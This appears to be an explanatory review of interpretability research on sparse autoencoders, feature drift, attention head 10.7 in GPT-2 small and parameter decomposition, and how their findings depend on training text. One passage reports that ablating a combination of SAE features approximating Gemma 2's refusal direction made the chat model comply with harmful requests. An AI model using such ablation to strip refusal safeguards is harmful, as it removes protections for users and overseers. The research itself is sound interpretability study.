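A concept may also take different forms in different texts. A question can be unanswerable because a passage omits the relevant fact, because an equation contains an undefined variable, or because it asks about a person nobody has heard of. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues looked for features that distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions in all of these cases (*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, 2025).

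They used existing SAEs with about 131,000 features each, for two layers of the chat version of Google's Gemma 2. They used 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a dataset of short passages with questions, to search for features that predicted whether a question was answerable. They also trained linear probes on the same examples for comparison. A probe assigns a weight to every number in the activation vector, whereas the test of an SAE feature fits only a slope and an intercept to that one feature.

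On new SQuAD questions, the best features in the later layer were about 80% accurate and the probes about 90%. The researchers then applied both to other datasets without retraining them:

- On equations, where the last line may contain a variable with no value, several features and the probe did well.
- On another set of passages with questions, a few of the features did as well as the probe.
- On yes/no questions, the features did badly.
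- On questions about the age of either a film star or an invented person, a few features did fairly well, but the probe did badly.

Neither method was consistently better on new kinds of text. Probes trained on different samples of SQuAD also varied a lot, although their weights were very similar. Rewording the instructions in SQuAD prompts made little difference to either method, so a test that changed only the wording would not have revealed the problem. Huang and colleagues' probe for the price task was similarly unreliable on changed prompts.

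The search was a large part of the problem. When Heindrich and colleagues searched each dataset separately, they found a feature for each one that was more than 80% accurate. Luck can't explain this, because on 600 questions, half of them answerable, the best of 131,000 unrelated features would reach only about 60%. The SAEs therefore had useful features for the other datasets, but the search on SQuAD didn't select them.

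Heindrich and colleagues take this as a sign that SAEs have potential but researchers need better ways to find features that generalise. However, the best feature for each dataset may not represent answerability. A feature for famous names would do well on the questions about film stars, and one for undefined variables would do well on the equations. If the model recognises unanswerable questions in several separate ways, no search on SQuAD could find one feature that covers them all. The experiment doesn't show whether this is the case or whether the search missed a general feature, because nobody tested whether the features found on one dataset changed the model's answers on the others.

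Combining up to five features improved accuracy on SQuAD, but on the other datasets the combinations generally did no better than the best single feature. Searching for features on the yes/no questions instead of SQuAD made the results on other datasets considerably worse. Heindrich and colleagues suggest that those questions were poor training data because the unanswerable ones were all of one kind, made by pairing a question with a passage about something similar.

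### Different features from the same text

Researchers need to know how much SAEs differ when trained on the same text before they can attribute a difference between two SAEs to their training text. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same text in the same order and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights.

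They paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other, choosing the pairs that gave the highest average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both led to the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.) Only 30% of the 131,000 features in an SAE for Llama 3 8B were shared, compared with 42% of about 33,000 in an SAE for the much smaller Pythia-160M. Among nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in each had no match in any of the others.

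Many of the unmatched features were still easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. So if an SAE trained on code lacks a feature, an SAE trained the same way with another seed might have learned it.

The variation between seeds depends on the type of SAE. ReLU SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty shared more features than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of small ReLU SAEs for GPT-2 had found over 90% shared. The two Qwen SAEs were ReLU SAEs, so the seed is a somewhat less likely explanation for their difference on refusal. Longer training also increased the overlap, while adding more features reduced it. A larger SAE might find rare concepts that a smaller one misses, but its full list of features would probably be less reproducible.

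The forum post *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* directly compares the effects of random seed and training text. Its author trained TopK SAEs with 12,288 features on one layer of GPT-2 small and counted how many features in one SAE had a close match in another.

| What differed between the two SAEs | Features with a match |
|---|---|
| Only the seed | about 55% |
| The Pile or RedPajama | 29% |
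| OpenWebText or RedPajama | 24% |
| OpenWebText or TinyStories | 15% |
| The Pile or TinyStories | 11% |
| TinyStories or RedPajama | 6% |

TinyStories is a collection of simple synthetic children's stories, and the other three are broad collections that include a lot of web text. Changing the text reduced the overlap much more than changing the seed did, even between two broad collections. The seed comparison serves as a baseline here, as repeated searches do for circuits.

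The evidence comes from one small model, with a single pair of SAEs for each comparison of texts. The matching method also let several features in one SAE match the same feature in the other, which makes all the percentages somewhat too high. More importantly, it compared only the directions of the features. Two SAEs with few matching directions may still reconstruct the activations about equally well, so the low overlap doesn't show that GPT-2 itself computes anything differently on children's stories.

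### Text that the model doesn't know well

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, suspected that SAE features vary between seeds partly because the SAEs are trained on text outside the model's distribution. They instead used each model to generate the training text, starting from only the beginning-of-sequence token. They then trained two TopK SAEs on that text with different seeds and measured the share of matching features.

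They compared this text with three collections of instructions in two Pythia models, which weren't trained to follow instructions. In Pythia-2.8B, the share was 29% with the model's own text and 13% to 22% with instructions. In Pythia-1.4B, it was 71.5% with the model's own text and 71.4%, 71.3% and 61.1% with instructions, so the advantage almost vanished for two of the three collections. Training Pythia-2.8B's SAEs on text by Pythia-1.4B gave 23%, which fits the idea that a model's own text suits it best.

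Results from ordinary web text count against the idea. In five other models, SAEs trained on the Pile shared more features between seeds than SAEs trained on the model's own text. The same was true of FineWeb, another web collection, in every model except GPT-2, where the model's own text was ahead (52.6% against 52.1%). Cho and colleagues attribute this to web text being diverse and already familiar to the models. If so, a narrow range of text might be as much of a problem as unfamiliar text, and instruction collections could have both problems.

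Each result also comes from comparing only two seeds. The idea is plausible for text that a model has rarely seen, but the seed still had a large effect when the text was familiar. In Llama 3.1 8B, only about 9% to 11% of the features matched between the two seeds for each of the three texts.

### Features that stay while their use changes

Another possibility is that the same features remain useful but are active at different times. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) proposes this to explain what happens when developers turn a base model into a chat model. The theory is about two versions of a model, but the experiments also varied the kind of text.

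Galichin and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 65,536 features on six base models, using general pretraining text, and measured the share of variance that the SAEs failed to explain. Switching the test text to chat raised this share by about 5%. Switching from the base model to the chat model as well added another 2% to 3%. The change of text therefore mattered more than the change of model, as it had for refusal in Qwen. Neither change raised the share much in the Qwen2.5 models, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the amount of conversation in the base models' training text.

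They also looked at tokens where the base and chat models' activations clearly differed on the same text. The SAE still reconstructed the chat model's activations fairly well, but only 10% to 50% of the features active in either model were active in both.

They tested this in more detail on refusal in Gemma 2 2B. They selected the 64 features that best distinguished harmful from harmless requests in the chat model, and combined them to approximate its refusal direction. The approximation had a cosine similarity of only 0.51 to the real direction, but removing it made the chat model comply with harmful requests almost as often as removing the real direction did. Features selected in the same way from the base model had much less effect, and only 5 of the 64 were in both sets.

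An SAE trained on general text from a base model therefore had features that, in combination, could control refusal. This fits the results for Qwen, where the Pile SAE also needed many features to do what one feature from the chat SAE did. In both general-text SAEs, the concept was spread over features that no reader would have labelled "refusal", so a researcher who looked for a single feature would have missed it.

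The evidence for drift is weaker on refusal because the base and chat models received the requests in different formats. The researchers read the chat model's activations at the end of its chat template and the base model's at a line break. Some of the difference between the two sets of 64 features could come from the format.

### What is missing for code and prose

Drift could also happen between kinds of text in a single model. A feature might be common in code and rare in prose, or appear alongside different features in each, and still represent the same thing. It is likewise unclear whether the attention heads that seemed more important on code do something different there or are just used more often.

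A limited search found no study that trains separate SAEs on the same model's activations for source code and for prose, then compares their features. The GPT-2 comparison doesn't fill this gap, because its corpora include broad collections such as the Pile and RedPajama, which contain both code and prose. Features from SAEs trained on mixed text seem to reflect some differences between the two, since they matched about half of Gordon and colleagues' clusters, many of which belong to one kind of text.

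A proper comparison would need several SAEs with different seeds for each kind of text. If code SAEs matched each other much better than they matched prose SAEs, the kind of text would have affected which features they learned. To find out whether the model also works differently on code and prose, researchers would have to run each feature on both, score its description on inactive as well as active tokens, and remove it to see whether the same predictions get worse. They could also decompose the model's weights instead of its activations, because the weights stay the same for any input text.

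## Accounts built to cover all of the training text

A model uses the same weights for a novel as for a Python file, so a complete account of what the weights do would apply to both. Researchers disagree about whether they can get such an account from the weights alone or have to study the model on particular text. A narrow dataset makes a mechanism much easier to find, but the resulting explanation may cover little of what the same parts of the model do on other text.

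### Reading a model from its weights

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), Elhage and colleagues described one-layer transformers without MLP blocks as collections of bigrams and skip-trigrams. A bigram predicts the next token from the current one. A skip-trigram also uses one earlier token. For example, if the current token is "in" and "keep" appeared some words earlier, "mind" becomes more likely. They wrote that researchers could read these patterns from the weights without running the model.

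A critic answered on a research forum with a language of four strings: ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. No set of skip-trigrams can predict the last letter in all four, because their contributions only add. If a positive sum favours T and a negative one favours F, the sums for A with C and B with D must be positive, and those for A with D and B with C must be negative. But the first two sums contain the same four numbers as the last two, so their totals can't have opposite signs.

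A one-layer transformer with two heads can predict the third letter from the first two. The first head attends to B whenever B is present, and then outputs nothing. If the string starts with A, the head attends to the second letter instead, and promotes T if that letter is C and F if it is D. The second head handles strings that start with B in the same way. This works because attending to one token takes attention away from the others.

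The critic imagined a head that suggests related nouns in news articles, but in Python files attends to keywords and outputs nothing. A table of the head's skip-trigrams would list the nouns but would not make it obvious that the head is inactive in code. The Llama 2 head that is dormant on Wikipedia text behaves similarly. The critic concluded that researchers should accept that a model's internals depend on its data, and work with that dependence.

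The best reply in the exchange compared skip-trigrams to proteins that compete to bind to a target. One could list how strongly each protein binds, or which proteins block which others in practice. The first list is harder to use, but it also predicts what happens in an untested mixture. Likewise, the full account of skip-trigrams includes the competition between them, and researchers can derive a simpler summary for any particular kind of text.

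The same participant worried most about explanations that hold only on narrow data. In the early days of the AI company Anthropic, this person studied how language models do arithmetic, using only arithmetic expressions, and immediately saw interesting patterns. On the full training text, however, the components also did other things, which were often their main function. The investigation was casual, but it illustrates a worse problem than incompleteness. Models seem to pack many circuits into the same components, which researchers call superposition, and a narrow dataset may activate only one of those circuits.

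There is still a good case for studying models on narrow data. Even the participant who distrusted such data compared a small network to a compiled operating system, which is far easier to reverse-engineer with examples of it running. Some questions are themselves narrow, such as why a model behaved strangely on one type of prompt. The account of induction heads also describes what they do on certain text, although induction applies to far more text than IOI does.

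Two participants thought that training a toy model on the narrow task might be at least as informative, because such a model has no unrelated circuits to complicate the analysis. But the toy model may solve the task differently from the large model. Researchers who trained small attention-only transformers on a symbolic version of IOI found that one layer with two heads could solve it perfectly, whereas the circuit in GPT-2 small has 26 heads.

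I think the worry about narrow data is a better reason to test more widely than to avoid starting with narrow data. The work on DoubleIO prompts started with the narrow circuit and used its failures to find missing connections.

One early attempt to cover all of the training text started with an attention head that had looked like a mistake in studies of narrow tasks.

### One attention head on ordinary web text

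Attention head 10.7 in GPT-2 small is one of the negative name movers in the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit, so it lowers the logit of the correct name on IOI sentences. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied what the head does across OpenWebText, which approximates GPT-2's training data.

They found that head 10.7 mainly prevents the model from wrongly repeating earlier words. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" as the next word. Head 10.7 attends to "love" in the prompt and lowers that token's logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

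Part of the evidence comes from the weights. The researchers calculated what the head would do if it attended only to a single token. For 84.7% of GPT-2's vocabulary, that token was among the ten whose logits the head lowered most. They then gave the head a query that represented a prediction of one token. In 95.7% of cases, the best-matching key was the one for that same token.

On real text, the researchers sampled from the 5% of predictions where the head helped most, which account for half of its reduction in the model's loss. About 80% of the sample met all three conditions for copy suppression: the model was already predicting a word from the context, the head attended to that word, and the head lowered that word's logit.

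The main test removes everything the head does except copy suppression. At each position, the researchers kept the head's output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. From each of these, they kept only the part that lowered that token's own logit. They replaced the rest with averages and calculated

share explained = 1 − D(copy suppression only) / D(head ablated)

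where D is the average KL divergence from the full model's predictions. If ablating the head gives a divergence of 0.010 and keeping only copy suppression gives 0.0023, the account explains 77% of the head's effect. The real figure was 76.9%. It covers the head's direct effect on the output, which is most of its effect on the loss.

| Test | Share explained |
|---|---|
| Both restrictions, KL divergence | 76.9% |
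| Only the restriction on the output | 81.1% |
| Only the restriction on attended tokens | 95.2% |
| Both restrictions, net change in loss | 82% |
| Both restrictions, absolute change in loss | 45% |
| Attention recalculated from predicted tokens alone | 25% |
| The same, with related words and fitted adjustments | 61% |

The two loss figures differ because the head makes almost as many predictions worse as it makes better, and errors in opposite directions cancel in the net figure but not in the absolute one. On KL divergence, each restriction alone also recovered over 50% of the effect of many heads that aren't copy suppressors, so 76.9% is less impressive than it would be if unrelated heads scored near zero.

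The last two rows test the explanation of where the head attends. In the main test, the head still calculated its own attention, and the researchers only discarded some of the tokens. In the stricter test, they recalculated the attention from how strongly the model was predicting each token in the context, which recovered only 25%. The figure rose to 61% when they allowed for related words, such as "prisons" and "prison", and fitted two adjustments for every token in the vocabulary.

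McDougall and colleagues say this shows that the head has other important functions. But in 39 of the 57 worst failures, the head attended most to a capitalised word, and the researchers suspect the test missed copy suppression there. The account seems right about the head's main function but incomplete about what triggers it. The researchers say they can't explain precisely when or how strongly the head acts.

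These results are also relevant to the forum dispute. The weights alone were enough to identify what the head does, but its attention on real text depended on information that the simplified calculation left out.

Researchers had given heads like 10.7 two names, depending on the text. On repeated random tokens, they called them anti-induction heads, because these heads lower the logit of the token that induction heads promote. On IOI sentences, they called them negative name movers. Head 10.7 scored highest of all the heads on both behaviours, which suggests that both names describe copy suppression on different text.

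The function also helps explain why ablating all the IOI name movers did so little damage. Without their prediction of the right name, the negative heads have less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the model's recovery to this drop in suppression.

The 76.9% is an average over web text, so it doesn't show whether the account works equally well on source code. It also covers only one of the model's 144 heads. Campregher and colleagues found that the strength of such heads varied with the type of answer, even within factual prompts.

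### Splitting every weight matrix into small parts

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) try to divide all of a model's attention and MLP weights at once, using a method they call adversarial parameter decomposition. The interpretability company Goodfire led the work.

The method writes each weight matrix W as a sum of rank-one matrices, which the paper calls subcomponents:

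W ≈ Σ U_c V_cᵀ

Each subcomponent measures how far the incoming vector x points along one direction, V_c, and outputs another direction, U_c, scaled by that amount. The subcomponents and a remainder, which training keeps small, sum exactly to the matrix W. W can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the method can separate mechanisms that share neurons.

Training then works as follows:

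1. A separate network looks at the model's activations and gives every subcomponent an importance g between 0 and 1 at each token. A penalty pushes these values down, so that each token needs few subcomponents.
2. The method multiplies each subcomponent by a mask m between g and 1. If g is 1, the subcomponent has to stay intact. If g is 0, the mask can remove it, keep it or keep any fraction of it.
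3. The model runs with the masked weights, and a further penalty measures the KL divergence from its original predictions.
4. Some of the masks are random. Others come from a search that adjusts them step by step to make the divergence as large as possible.

A last penalty discourages subcomponents that many tokens need, because a single rank-one matrix can otherwise combine two unrelated jobs.

### Why random and average ablations miss errors

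The fourth step matters because contributions can cancel. Suppose a decomposition marks 200 subcomponents as unnecessary for a prediction. Half each add 0.1 to the logit of a wrong token, and the other half each subtract 0.1. Removing all 200 leaves the logit unchanged, which hides their individual effects. Mean ablation doesn't reveal these effects either, because the average contributions also cancel.

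Random masks are only slightly better, because they keep roughly half of each group and so typically change the logit by about 0.4. A search for the most damaging masks would keep the 100 subcomponents that add to the logit and remove the 100 that subtract from it, which raises the logit by 10. The prediction depends on the balance between these subcomponents, so the decomposition incorrectly classes them as unnecessary.

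A decomposition can also invent parts that are too specialised. It might replace one mechanism with several near-copies and mark only one as important on each kind of text. The predictions look right with the other copies off, but the output becomes too large if the masks turn some of them back on. Random masks can catch this error as well, but a test that removes everything unimportant at once would miss it. This error is especially bad for a comparison of prose and code, because the decomposition would show two mechanisms where the model has one.

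Bushnaq and colleagues checked for such splitting by training decompositions with half, one, two and four times the original number of subcomponents. The number of subcomponents in use stayed at about 6,500 to 7,000. In transcoders, networks trained to imitate MLP blocks using sparse features, the number of features in use rose roughly in line with the number available.

### The scores on a small model

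The decomposed model has 67 million parameters and four layers. Bushnaq and colleagues trained it on part of the Pile and left its token embeddings out of the decomposition. They divided the other 24 weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 ended up in use. A token needs 205 of these on average.

Many of the subcomponents are easy to describe. One is active on "and", "or" and "but", and another on line breaks. In the second layer's attention, most of the subcomponents that help determine where to attend have weights in every head, which suggests that heads may not be the natural units of an account.

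The original model's loss was 2.71. It rose to 2.72 with all the subcomponents intact and the remainder left out, to 2.84 with random masks, and to 2.99 with the importance values used as masks. The last two increases are larger than they look, because the original model reached a loss of 2.84 after about 27% of its training and 2.99 after about 9%.

With the most damaging masks, the result depends on how long the search runs:

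| Search steps | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

Setting all the model's weight matrices to zero gives about 67. Bushnaq and colleagues say the decomposition is somewhat robust to 20 steps and not at all robust to 160. They argue that complete robustness wouldn't necessarily be desirable, which leaves open how many steps a faithful decomposition should be robust to.

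### Six parts or 150

The researchers also looked for the subcomponents responsible for individual predictions. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They searched for the smallest set of subcomponents that preserved this prediction, once with damaging masks and once without.

| How they chose the set | Subcomponents | Probability of "her", set alone | Probability under damaging masks |
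|---|---|---|---|
| Without damaging masks | 6 | 0.895 | below 0.0005 |
| With damaging masks | 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |

Some of the six subcomponents carry the information that a princess is female to the next position, and the others respond to a verb that a pronoun often follows. Together they predict "her" with higher probability than the full model does, but they leave out the subcomponents that suppress competing predictions. A set of 14 subcomponents chosen with random masks also fell below 0.0005.

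Bushnaq and colleagues think this problem probably affects any method that uses masking to find important subnetworks without searching for damaging masks, which would include much circuit research. Earlier results make this plausible. The isolated IOI circuit also outperformed GPT-2 on DoubleIO prompts because the ablation removed a competing signal.

One objection is that the search creates combinations of weights that never occur when the model runs normally, so a part that matters only in such a combination might not belong in an explanation of normal behaviour. Another of the paper's examples partly answers this. After "<u,v", the model predicts ">" with a probability of 0.547. Removing the second attention layer's output subcomponents for this prediction from the otherwise intact model lowers the probability to 0.015. When they are removed from the chosen set instead, the probability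 is near 1 if the rest of the model is off, but 0.021 under damaging masks. Only the test with damaging masks therefore gave a result close to that of removing the subcomponents from the full model.

This evidence comes from only a few prompts in one small model. It supports the doubts about circuits that researchers have tested only by switching off the rest of the model, but it doesn't show how many published circuits would fail.

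### Chosen ablations and chosen text

The search in this method changes which parts of the model are on but keeps the text the same, so an account that is robust to damaging masks may still fail on new or deliberately difficult text. The worst-case tests of the IOI circuit instead kept the circuit fixed and looked for the prompts on which it did worst.

An account can transfer to new text and still fail under some masks. The six subcomponents for "princess" pass a small transfer test, predicting "her" after "The lady lost", again with a probability of 0.895, but the damaging masks still destroy their prediction on the original sentence. A decomposition could also withstand every mask on familiar text and fail on an unfamiliar file. The network that assigns the importance values was trained on the Pile, so it might mark a subcomponent as unnecessary on text where the model needs it.

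Bushnaq and colleagues don't report their main scores separately for each source of text, and none of those scores comes from a test on text unlike the training data. Some subcomponents are active mostly on markup and code, but that doesn't show whether the decomposition is as accurate there as on prose.

The method could still help with that comparison. If 1,000 tokens in a batch need a subcomponent, half of them prose and half code, splitting it into one subcomponent for prose and one for code would lower the last penalty by about 10%. Training therefore favours the split, but the masks allow it only if turning the code part on or off in prose leaves the predictions unchanged, and likewise for the prose part in code. A split that survived a long search on both kinds of text would be good evidence that the model itself has separate parts for prose and code. The current decomposition isn't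 robust enough to support that conclusion.
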